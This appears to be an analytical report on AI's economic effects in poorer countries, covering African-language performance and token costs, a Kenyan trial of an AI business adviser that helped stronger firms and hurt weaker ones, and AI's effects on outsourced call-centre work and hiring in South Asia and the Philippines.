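Language models learn from text, and nearly half of all web content is in English (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, 2025). According to *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024), Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof each had less than 50 million characters of usable web text, or roughly 100 ordinary books. A model can apply some of what it learned in English, such as arithmetic, to other languages, but it still has to interpret a question written in Wolof.

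A lack of tests makes AI's weaknesses in African languages harder to notice and fix. Until recently, most tests in these languages covered simple tasks such as sorting news by topic, and translating harder English tests by machine introduces errors. Money is probably not the main obstacle to better tests, since Adelani and colleagues paid about $356 in Nigeria and $550 in South Africa for human translations of 1,020 test items.

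### How the same sentence costs more

Models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or parts of a single character. Developers choose tokens based on which sequences are common in their training text. A common English word is therefore usually one token, while an Amharic word may take nine. AI companies charge by the token, and models write one token after another, so text that needs more tokens is more expensive and takes longer to produce.

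In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted the tokens in about 1,000 sentences translated into 19 African languages. GPT-5's tokenizer produced an average of 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.87 in Swahili and 8.97 in Amharic. The table applies these averages to a 20-word clinic reminder, using Somide's GPT-5 price of $10 per million output tokens and assuming a writing speed of 100 tokens a second.

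| Language | Words | Tokens | Cost of a million reminders | Time to write one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 20 | 24 | $244 | 0.2 seconds |
| Swahili, same number of words | 20 | 37 | $374 | 0.4 seconds |
| Swahili, fewer words | 16 | 30 | $299 | 0.3 seconds |
| Amharic, same number of words | 20 | 179 | $1,794 | 1.8 seconds |
| Amharic, fewer words | 14 | 126 | $1,256 | 1.3 seconds |

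Somide's ratios compare tokens per word, not tokens per message. One Swahili word can express a whole English phrase. *Nitawaambia*, for example, means "I will tell them". The same message therefore tends to need fewer words in Swahili or Amharic than in English, and the published ratios of 1.54 and 7.36 overstate how many extra tokens it needs. The rows with fewer words correct for this. With the word counts assumed here, the ratios are about 1.2 for Swahili and 5.1 for Amharic.

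Somide estimates that a service answering a million queries a month would pay $1.35 million a year in Amharic and $183,000 in English. This assumes that every query and every reply is 1,000 words long. At 50 words each, the bills would be about $67,000 and $9,000, and an Amharic exchange would cost roughly half a cent. That cost matters to a free service with millions of users, but much less to a bank. AI companies also bill in dollars, so when the naira fell from 900 to 1,360 per dollar between January 2024 and June 2026, the cost in naira rose by about half, whatever the language.

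Switching models can save far more. Google's Gemma 4 has many more tokens for the Ethiopic script and a lower price per token, which together cut the Amharic bill by 96%. Somide suggests that builders can switch without a predictable loss of quality, because languages that need more tokens did not score lower on accuracy tests. But those scores all came from GPT-4o, so they don't show how good another model's answers would be. A shortage of training text may matter more for accuracy than the number of tokens, since GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof and 59% in Amharic, even though Wolof needs far fewer tokens per word.

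### IrokoBench and the gap in 2024

IrokoBench, the source of some of those scores, was the first broad test of harder tasks in African languages. Professional translators put English questions into 17 languages, from Amharic to Zulu. The test has three parts: 500 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography and law, 250 school maths problems, and 600 pairs of sentences for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

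OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, averaging 59.0% in the African languages against 86.9% in English. Results for individual languages varied enormously.

| Language | Knowledge questions, GPT-4o | Maths problems, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 87% | 84% |
| Swahili | 77% | 79% |
| Hausa | 67% | 65% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 62% |
| Amharic | 60% | 58% |
| Wolof | 38% | 28% |
| Ewe | 34% | 9% |

Guessing would get 25% of the knowledge questions right, so GPT-4o had little usable knowledge in Ewe. The Lingala sentence-pair test looks faulty, because every model scored about 33%, the same as guessing, even though GPT-4o got 61% of the Lingala knowledge questions right.

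Translating the questions into English first helped weaker models. It raised the average maths score of Gemma 2, an open model that anyone can download, from 28.5% to 46.1%. But it lowered GPT-4o's score from 52.6% to 42.6%, presumably because the translation program made more mistakes than GPT-4o did in reading the original.

*AfroBench* (2023), a larger collection of tests, covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. On these tests, the performance gap between English and African languages was smaller for the leading commercial models than for open ones.

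### How far newer models have closed it

The most recent figures come from *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic tested its models on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions similar to the IrokoBench knowledge questions, and reports each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. On the same scale, GPT-4o's IrokoBench scores were 89% and 70% respectively. The improvement is much too large to be explained by differences between the two tests.

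However, Anthropic's cheapest model in the comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches only 94.0% of its English score in Swahili and 87.0% in Yoruba. If it answered 85% of questions correctly in English, it would answer about 74% correctly in Yoruba, and its errors would rise from 15 in 100 to 26. A service for poor farmers is more likely to use a cheap model than the best one. Anthropic also ran all the models at the setting that lets them reason longest, which uses more tokens.

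Anthropic's table includes only two sub-Saharan languages, Swahili and Yoruba, both of which have tens of millions of speakers. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) covers a wider set and reports results for Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model appears to have scored 94% in English and 83% in African languages on the IrokoBench knowledge questions. That gap of about 11 points is smaller than GPT-4o's 27, though the two averages may cover different languages.

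The gap also looks larger when the questions are about African life. In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) asked models to check claims against documents in ten African languages. On claims about local culture and news, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right about 82% of the time in those languages and 97.5% of the time in English. Its error rate was about seven times as high in the African languages, although the claims differed between languages, so some may have been harder.

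Writing is harder for AI models than answering multiple-choice questions. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that older models struggled most with translating into African languages, although one such model, Gemini 2.0, sorted text by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation has improved quickly too. In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which tests translation of scientific texts, the fluency rating rose from 1.3 with GPT-4o to 3.6 with GPT-5.4 for Amharic, and from 3.3 to 4.3 for Hausa.

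AI models may still have much to improve in smaller languages such as Wolof. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at translating general text from Wolof into English, with a score of 0.56, compared with its 0.76 from French into English. Newer models have probably narrowed this gap, but there are no comparable figures for them.

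### Speech

Many of the people who could gain most from AI can't read well or would rather talk, and phone services such as Ask Viamo Anything rely on speech. These services usually convert the caller's words to text, pass the text to a language model and read the answer aloud. Errors compound across these steps. If the software transcribes 85% of questions correctly and the model answers 82% of those correctly, the caller gets a right answer only about 70% of the time.

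*Afri-MCQA* tests models with multiple-choice questions about African culture. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76% right when the questions were typed in African languages, only 2.4 points below its English score. When the questions were spoken, its accuracy ranged from 51% to 82% depending on the language. Small open models scored under 26%, too low for a voice assistant that runs offline on a phone.

These results do not include the share of words that software gets wrong, the usual measure of speech recognition. They are also weak evidence of how well it would work on a call from a noisy market on a bad line. A health ministry planning a voice service would need to test it with recordings of its own callers, including people with regional accents and people who mix two languages in a sentence.

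### Models adapted to African languages

Developers can also train an open model further on text in African languages. UlizaLlama, for example, is a Swahili version of Meta's Llama that the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health built for PROMPTS, its text-message service for mothers. Adapted models can run on an organisation's own computers, which keeps patients' data in the country and avoids per-token fees.

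Training models on African languages has had mixed results. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) gives scores on the IrokoBench sentence pairs for several models before and after such training. The African average of the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rose by only about 0.3 points. The model gained 4 points in Oromo and 3 in Yoruba, but it scored lower in several other languages and lost nearly 4 points in English. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), models adapted to African languages were worse than the originals at tutoring English speakers in those languages.

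Training for a single task seems to work better. In the *AfrIFact* study, an adapted model with 14 billion parameters at first checked health claims no better than chance. After further training on about 2,300 examples, its accuracy rose from 34% to 60%. Three worked examples in the prompt helped even more in one test, raising accuracy from 34% to 77%, so unfamiliarity with the task probably explains some of the initial failure. Without special training, GPT-5.2 roughly matched the best of these results. For a general assistant, waiting for the next frontier model may therefore be better than adapting an old one. The case for adaptation is stronger for a narrow service or for a language that large companies neglect.

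### Is low use due to language or income?

Countries whose main language has little digital text also tend to be poor, and either factor could explain low AI use there. Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compared 147 countries and economies using the company's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries whose dominant language has little digital text and 21.3% in the others. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap from about 11 percentage points to 2.1.

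On this estimate, language accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. The effect is still substantial for the countries concerned, since about 12% of people would use AI without the language effect, instead of 10%. The margin of error is wide, from 0.4 to 3.8 percentage points, and two of the study's three alternative methods gave results statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The country labels are also crude. Benin and Chad count as having a well-supported language, apparently because French is official there, but Côte d'Ivoire does not, even though French is official there too. Few people in rural Chad are comfortable in French. Such mislabelling usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, so language may matter more than estimated.

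In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from April to September 2024. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the share of the population that knows English. African languages hardly appeared. Use was generally very low for languages that scored below about 65% on a standard test of AI models, and the five African languages with scores averaged 41%.

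Poor performance could explain the low use of African languages, but so could the kind of people who used AI in 2024. Students and office workers in Nairobi or Lagos often study and work in English. The sample also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it would have missed anyone who tried Hausa once, got a bad answer and gave up. If poor performance was the main obstacle, use of Swahili and Yoruba should have risen since the models improved. Newer chat records could show whether it did.

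Governments also report poor support for local languages. The World Bank found that this, along with limited skills and connectivity, is a central barrier to public-facing AI services, especially in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

### What the language gap does to the economic estimates

None of the economy-wide estimates discussed so far has a separate term for language. The IMF's preparedness index does not measure whether AI works in the languages people speak. The ILO's exposure scores are the same for a shop assistant who works in English and one who works in Wolof. The savings per task come mostly from trials in English. These estimates therefore implicitly assume that AI performs as well in other languages as in English once people use it.

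For office work, this assumption may be nearly right. English and French are official languages in many African countries, Swahili is widely used at work in East Africa, and the best models work well in all three. The task-based estimates place most of the gain in services, where workers are most likely to use one of these languages. This may be one reason formal firms in Kenya and Nigeria use AI about as much as American ones.

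The assumption is least likely to hold for farmers, patients and market traders, on whom the more hopeful estimates depend. In the IMF's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, farming provides 0.8 of the 2.1 percentage points of extra productivity. If poor language support halved farming's gain, the total would fall to 1.7 points. The IMF's estimate for current conditions needs less correction because it starts from actual use, which is already lower because language puts some people off.

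The most useful experiment would give similar workers the same AI tool in English and in their own language and compare their output. Nobody seems to have run it, so the effect of language on productivity is a guess. It is reasonable to assume in a forecast for 2035 that models will handle text in Swahili or Yoruba as well as in English, since the best ones nearly do already. The same assumption for Ewe, or for spoken advice in most African languages, depends on progress that nobody has yet measured.

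## An AI business adviser for small firms in Kenya

In a randomised trial in Kenya, an AI adviser seems to have helped small firms that were already doing well and harmed weaker ones. This is a reason to doubt the way economists usually estimate national gains from AI, which is to apply one average saving to everyone who uses it. The trial also tracked the revenue and profit of whole businesses in a poorer country, which is unusual because most studies time a worker on a single task.

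### How the trial worked

Otis, Clarke and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited business owners across Kenya in 2023 through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. They kept 640 who ran a business and completed three surveys. Participants were 26 years old on average, about two-thirds were men, and 53% had finished college. Most sold food or clothes, farmed, or offered computer services. Their businesses made an average profit of 19,550 shillings a month, or roughly $120.

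The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive the adviser, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 reached through WhatsApp. Its instructions were to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly solutions and answer each question with three to five suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong and showed them how to describe their business in detail in their questions.

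The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the ILO. The guides served as a placebo because earlier research had found that owners rarely use such guides. Offering something to both groups made it less likely that owners with the adviser would report better results just because someone had tried to help them.

Some owners in both groups had already used AI. The appendix reports that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but the researchers' later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026), reports that 80% had never used any such tool. The two figures can't both be right. If the 36% is correct, the trial measured what a tailored adviser adds to the AI that many owners could already use, which may differ from the effect of AI on someone who has none.

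In four surveys over the next two months, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past 7 days and the past 30 days. The researchers combined these four figures into an index, measured in standard deviations, and adjusted it for how each business had done before. The figures are very noisy. In the later surveys, average monthly revenue was 7% higher among owners with the adviser than among those without it, but weekly revenue was 2% lower.

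### A gain for some and a loss for others

The table groups owners by whether they scored below or above the median on the same index before the trial. The effects and 95% confidence intervals come from the 2024 working paper by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. The p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least that large if the adviser had no effect, come from the paper's latest version.

| Group | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit | p-value, latest version |
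| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | no clear change | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% | below 0.01 |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% | 0.07 |

The harm to weaker businesses is therefore better established than the benefit to stronger ones. The gap between the two groups was 0.27 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.013. The working paper gives a confidence interval for the gap that starts at −0.06, which is inconsistent with that p-value and is probably a typo for 0.06.

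The average effect across all owners is near zero, but the estimate is imprecise. As a share of the control group's monthly profits, the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 17%. The trial therefore rules out a very large average gain, but not one large enough to matter to a shopkeeper.

The estimates have changed since the first version of the paper, although the experiment is the same. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) originally reported a gain of just over 20% for stronger businesses and a loss of roughly 10% for weaker ones. *Management Science* has since accepted the paper under the title *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The new abstract gives a loss of nearly 10% and a more cautious account of the gain, that high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The gap between the two effects has narrowed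 from 0.27 standard deviations to just over 0.20.

If the gain for stronger businesses is real, the adviser is very good value. The 2024 working paper compares the gain with the 10% to 15% improvements from successful human training and mentoring programmes. The adviser cost a few dollars, while most of those programmes cost hundreds of dollars per participant.

### Why weaker businesses may have lost

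Otis and colleagues suggest that weaker owners followed generic advice, such as advertising and cutting prices, while stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

One of the published chats shows how ordinary advice could do damage. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included giving a free litre to anyone who bought ten. Suppose the seller pays 50 shillings a litre and charges 55. Ten litres bring in 550 shillings, but eleven litres also cost 550, so the seller makes no profit on the sale. The chat doesn't show whether the seller tried this, but the seller did try yoghurt after the adviser suggested other dairy products,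 and reported that it hadn't worked.

One owner from the stronger half, who ran a fast-food stall, objected that special dishes would raise prices and might scare away customers on low incomes. The owner later tried one special meal, found the returns fair and asked whether to change the whole menu.

In the chat records, owners of stronger businesses did not appear to ask better questions than owners of weaker ones. In both groups, nearly nine in ten owners used the adviser, the typical user sent eight or nine messages, and the questions covered similar topics. Otis and colleagues also trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was in the stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. It did no better with the adviser's answers.

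The groups differed more in how they described changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on this share among stronger owners. It made stronger owners about 10 percentage points more likely to mention the AI and increased their use of unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", by about a fifth. The researchers take these words as a sign of more specific changes.

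This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Among stronger owners without the adviser, 55% mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than the share among weaker owners who had it. So discounts and advertising can't be bad for business in general, and the explanation works only if they suited the weaker firms less well. Nobody measured how any particular discount affected profits. Owners who were doing well may also have been more inclined to credit the AI.

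The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, and it replaced an earlier one. In 2023 they thought weaker owners had done worse because those owners asked for help with harder problems. The measures the researchers had chosen in advance, such as management practices, time management and innovation, showed no consistent pattern. Management practices had little room to improve, however, because owners already reported following 13 of the 16 on average.

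### How an average can mislead a forecast

Suppose a country's weaker firms each make a profit of 10,000 shillings a month and its stronger firms 30,000, and an AI adviser lowers profits by 10% at the weaker firms and raises them by 15% at the stronger ones. The effect on total profits depends on how many firms of each kind there are. All the figures are illustrative.

| Firms out of 100 | Total profit before | Change with the adviser |
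| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 weaker, 50 stronger | 2,000,000 | +175,000 (+8.8%) |
| 80 weaker, 20 stronger | 1,400,000 | +10,000 (+0.7%) |
| 90 weaker, 10 stronger | 1,200,000 | −45,000 (−3.8%) |

A forecaster who had studied only the stronger firms, perhaps because they were the ones that signed up, would predict a gain of 15% everywhere, which is about 21 times too high for the second country. A forecaster who ran a trial there would find almost no effect and might conclude that AI advice is useless, although offering it only to the stronger firms would raise total profits by 6.4%. Both forecasters would also miss that 80 of the 100 owners had become poorer.

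The Kenyan sample raises the same problem. It consists of young Facebook users, mostly with some college education, who completed three surveys before the trial began. Kenya as a whole may have a much larger share of firms that would respond like the sample's weaker half, or weaker firms elsewhere may respond differently. The participants were also spread across the country, so the trial would have missed losses at any competitors that lost customers to the stronger firms. The effects could also change over time, since owners who see their profits fall may stop taking the advice.

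### Experiments in which AI narrows the gap

In Argentina, AI helped less educated people most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 the same business problem. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, then wrote a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. The researchers randomly chose who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The exercise took about 21 minutes, and good answers earned up to $18 in gift cards.

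Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.834 in the more educated one, which narrowed the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139.

Everyone then answered further questions without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than less educated participants who had not, so they had probably understood something about the problem as well as copying an answer. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations below more educated participants who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task even with little effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard.

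The Argentine and Kenyan studies involved different tasks and compared different groups. Cruces and colleagues compared people by education, while the Kenyan study compared businesses by past performance. A college graduate can run a struggling shop, so AI could narrow the gap between graduates and others while widening the gap between strong and struggling shops.

Skill in using AI may also matter. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except AI. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on a final exam, against 48% for the others. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained most from ChatGPT. Students who were good at asking it questions and checking its answers gained more,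 especially if they were beginners.

These results are hard to apply to Kenyan traders. The participants were students at one American university, mostly engineers. Twenty people dropped out of the group without AI, compared with 9 from the ChatGPT group. The paper also describes its measure of skill with AI as students' own assessment in one place and as inferred from their behaviour in another. In Kenya, owners who had often used ChatGPT before the trial did not gain noticeably more than the rest, though frequent use is not the same as skill.

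### Why a set task differs from running a business

The researchers chose the problem for the Argentine participants and supplied all the relevant information. A good draft from the assistant was most of what the participants needed. A new call-centre agent is in a similar position, because the customer brings the problem.

A Kenyan shopkeeper has to decide what to ask the AI adviser and describe the business to it, because it can't see the shop's accounts, customers or nearby competitors. Owners who used the adviser received more than 20 suggestions on average. The shopkeeper then has to choose among the suggestions, find the money to carry one out and wait to see whether customers respond.

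Suppose five of those suggestions would change profits by −10%, −5%, 0%, 5% and 15%, an average gain of 1%. An owner who recognises the best one gains 15%, while an owner who picks the most familiar one might lose 10%. Wider access to the same advice would then increase inequality, even though the advice was slightly helpful on average. If all five suggestions were useful, a poor choice would do little harm and the owners who know least would have the most to gain. This is more likely when the problem is clear and the answer is easy to check.

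This explanation fits the two trials but doesn't cover every case. Cruces and colleagues cite a university debating competition in which AI helped the most able participants most, although a debate is a fairly well-defined task. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers that found gains mainly among experienced developers, whereas other programming studies found larger gains for juniors. The most direct test would be to give the same Kenyan owners both a set problem and an open-ended adviser, and compare who gains from each.

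AI has also improved greatly since GPT-4. A newer model might request the milk seller's costs before suggesting a free litre. This could reduce the losses among weaker firms, but only if owners can supply the figures. So the Kenyan results are better evidence that effects can differ between owners than of the size of the losses with today's models.

### Training and redesign

Helping firms work out where to use AI appears valuable, at least for ambitious start-ups. *Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper, reports a trial with 515 start-ups in an international accelerator, a short programme that helps new companies grow. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarised the paper in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* The trial ran in September and October 2025, according to its registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. Some firms learned how other companies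 had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended the common programme without this training.

The trained firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their average revenue was 1.9 times that of the other firms. But the largest gains were in the top tenth of firms, so the average is a poor measure of a typical firm's gain. As an extreme example, if 90 of 100 firms stayed at $100 in revenue and the other ten rose from $100 to $1,000, average revenue would also be 1.9 times as high.

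The accelerator trial is only a limited guide for weaker businesses in poorer countries. Its participants were high-growth companies that had sought out a selective programme, and the training taught them to find more uses for AI. The Kenyan owners already had plenty of suggestions. If the proposed explanation is right, they needed help rejecting bad ones, and training that simply encouraged them to use AI more could increase their losses.

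More structure may help less skilled users. In the Texas experiment, beginners who received a list of essential topics and the order to study them in averaged 45% on the exam, compared with 38% for beginners who used ChatGPT without the list. The difference was only weakly significant, but the list seemed to help students who were less skilled with AI the most. An extra hour of study each day made no difference.

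An equivalent for shopkeepers might be an adviser that asks about costs and stock before it answers, and calculates how many extra sales would cover the cost of a discount. The researchers in the Kenyan trial suggest giving the AI more information about each business and warning owners about tactics that destroy their margins. They tested neither change, so a government or charity should test such an adviser with weaker firms before offering it, and report those firms' results separately.

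## AI in call centres and other exported services

Customer-support agents do the kind of well-defined work in which AI tends to help weaker workers most. Many people in the Philippines, India and other developing countries do this and other office work for foreign companies, in an industry known as business process outsourcing. But because the clients are foreign, and the AI often is too, higher productivity in these jobs may not make the exporting country richer.

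### The customer-support study

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Of these, 89% worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and some were employed by outsourcing firms. Their customers were small American businesses, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes.

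The AI tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

The study was not a randomised trial, although the World Bank lists it as one in its table of productivity research. The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training. Managers decided which agents went first. The company also ran a randomised pilot, but it involved only about 50 agents, and the researchers had no information on its control group.

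They therefore compared how each agent's work changed on getting the tool with how the work of agents without it changed over the same months:

issues resolved per hour = agent effect + month effect + experience effect + β × (1 if the agent has the tool, otherwise 0) + error

The agent effect removes lasting differences between agents, and β is the gain from the tool. Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But the agents who got the tool were already resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. After the adjustments, the gain was 0.30 issues an hour, or 15%.

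Managers could still have given the tool to agents who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the date each agent got the tool with the date the first person on the agent's team got it. The estimated gain rose to 0.55 issues an hour, so managers' choices probably did not inflate the 15%. The 15% comes from only some of the agents, because outsourcing firms did not always record whether problems had been solved. The number of chats handled per hour, which was recorded for all agents, also rose by about 15%.

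The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues, while the most skilled fifth showed no clear gain and a slight drop in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top customer-service agents. At the American company, new agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Some of this improvement came from learning. During outages, agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Agents' written English also improved, especially outside the United States, and fewer new agents quit.

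GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, which can handle many support chats without an agent. The study is good evidence of the effects of giving agents an AI assistant, but a poor guide to what happens when a company lets AI answer customers directly.

### Who receives the gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay or on how many people the company hired, so they couldn't tell who benefited financially from the 15% productivity gain. The money could have gone to the agents, the outsourcing firm, the foreign client or the company that sells the software.

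Agents could earn more through bonuses, which depend on targets such as chats per hour. Managers estimated that bonuses make up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. But an employer can raise the targets once most agents meet them. If AI lets a newcomer catch up in two months, experienced agents are also easier to replace and have a weaker case for higher pay.

An outsourcing firm's share of the saving from AI depends on its contract. If the client pays for each issue resolved, the firm needs fewer agents to earn the same revenue and keeps the saving until rivals with similar tools offer a lower price. If the client pays by the hour, the client needs fewer hours and gets the saving at once.

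Output per worker can rise while the exporting country's income falls, as this example with illustrative figures shows. Suppose 1,000 agents each work 2,000 hours a year, resolve two issues an hour and earn their employer $10 an hour from a foreign client. AI then raises their output by 15%, to 2.3 issues an hour, and the employer pays a foreign software company $1,000 a year for each agent. The country's income here is the revenue minus the cost of the software.

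| Case | Issues a year | Agents needed | Revenue | Software | Income for the country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 4.0 million | 1,000 | $20.0m | none | $20.0m |
| With AI, same amount of work | 4.0 million | 870 | $17.4m | $0.9m | $16.5m (−17%) |
| With AI, 30% more work | 5.2 million | 1,130 | $22.6m | $1.1m | $21.5m (+7%) |
| With AI, client's chatbot takes 40% of the work | 2.4 million | 522 | $10.4m | $0.5m | $9.9m (−50%) |

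In every case with AI, each agent resolves 15% more issues, and a study of the agents would correctly report that gain. But if the amount of work stays the same, the client saves $2.6 million, the software company earns $0.9 million and the exporting country loses $3.5 million. Even if all 130 agents who are no longer needed found jobs in which they each produced $10,000 a year, the country would still be $2.2 million worse off. To break even without those new jobs, it would need about 21% more work from abroad.

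The result depends heavily on the contract. If the client kept paying $5 per issue for the same amount of work, the country's income would fall by only 4%, and would be slightly higher than before once the 130 agents had those other jobs. Clients are more likely to keep paying the same price for specialised work, where they have few other suppliers, than for routine support.

A forecaster who multiplies a 15% productivity gain by the size of the industry assumes that prices and the amount of work stay the same. If an export industry lowers its prices, the benefit goes to customers abroad, whereas a lower price at a local shop or clinic benefits people in the same country.

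### Fewer job listings in South Asia

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from online listings. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) analysed 28 million listings in South Asia from 2020 to 2025, most of them for office jobs in Indian cities. After ChatGPT was released, monthly listings fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that are most exposed to AI and in which it is least likely to need human involvement, such as call-centre work and software development. Listings did not fall in exposed occupations that depend more on human judgement or personal contact, such as medicine and teaching. The largest slowdowns were in entry-level and middle-skilled jobs and in business services.

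The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole 20% to AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom during the pandemic. Listings for software developers would probably have fallen anyway. Doctors and teachers are a poor comparison because there was no such hiring boom in their professions.

Listings can also fall without any fall in employment. Industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. At that rate, a centre with 1,000 agents would have to hire 600 a year to stay the same size. If AI made the work more pleasant and only 48% left, the centre would hire 480, or 20% fewer, and still employ 1,000 people. Existing agents would benefit, but graduates looking for a first job would find fewer openings.

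Firms with foreign owners or customers slowed their hiring more than local ones, according to the World Bank's 2026 report, which used data on about 196,000 South Asian firms. Multinational companies can easily move automated work to another country, and local firms have been slower to adopt AI. The report gives the overall fall in job listings as 1.6%, which is the effect of moving from fairly low to fairly high exposure to AI. The larger 20% fall applies only to the most exposed occupations in which AI can most easily replace people.

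The South Asian result is compatible with the bank's 84-economy study, which found no clear fall outside high-income countries. Few people write software or answer foreign customers in many of the study's 42 low- and middle-income countries, so a large fall in a few occupations in Bangalore could easily be too small to show in the average. The bank also cites a Chinese study that found fewer listings for entry-level, well-paid and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities.

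AI has also created some openings. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the share of South Asian job listings related to AI rose from 2.9% to 6.5%, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* Jobs that require AI skills pay nearly 30% more than other white-collar jobs, but few people who would otherwise have started in a call centre are likely to qualify for them.

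### Exports are still growing

Hiring has slowed in India's outsourcing industry, but exports have not. In the presentation *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, Ohnsorge (2026), the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, describes a surge in exports alongside rapid adoption of AI, with data up to mid-2025. The presentation also refers to "job losses" among younger workers with upper-middle skills, but its evidence covers job listings and wages, not the number of people employed. AI could explain both the rising exports and the slower hiring if it let existing staff do more, but firms may also have had spare staff left over from the pandemic boom.

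Employment in the industry has continued to rise in the Philippines. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), an opinion article that identifies entry-level jobs as the main problem. Contact centres alone had 1.68 million full-time employees by June 2026, up about 4%, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The 1.68 million figure comes from a trade association, which may count jobs differently from the source of the 1.9 million figure.

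*PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the association credits AI with helping to create new services and kinds of job. The industry was growing before generative AI and might have grown faster without it, so rising employment is not evidence for this claim. It does show that AI had not yet caused an overall loss of jobs by mid-2026.

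The industry's plans suggest that future growth will bring fewer jobs. Its main association, IBPAP, had set targets of 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in export revenue, and was revising its forecast for 2026 (Ayeng, 2026, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*). In July it lowered its 2028 forecasts for revenue and employment (菲律宾商报, 2026, *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測*). It now expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Revenue was $40 billion in 2025, so this would be growth of 2.7% to 8.1% a year before adjusting for inflation.

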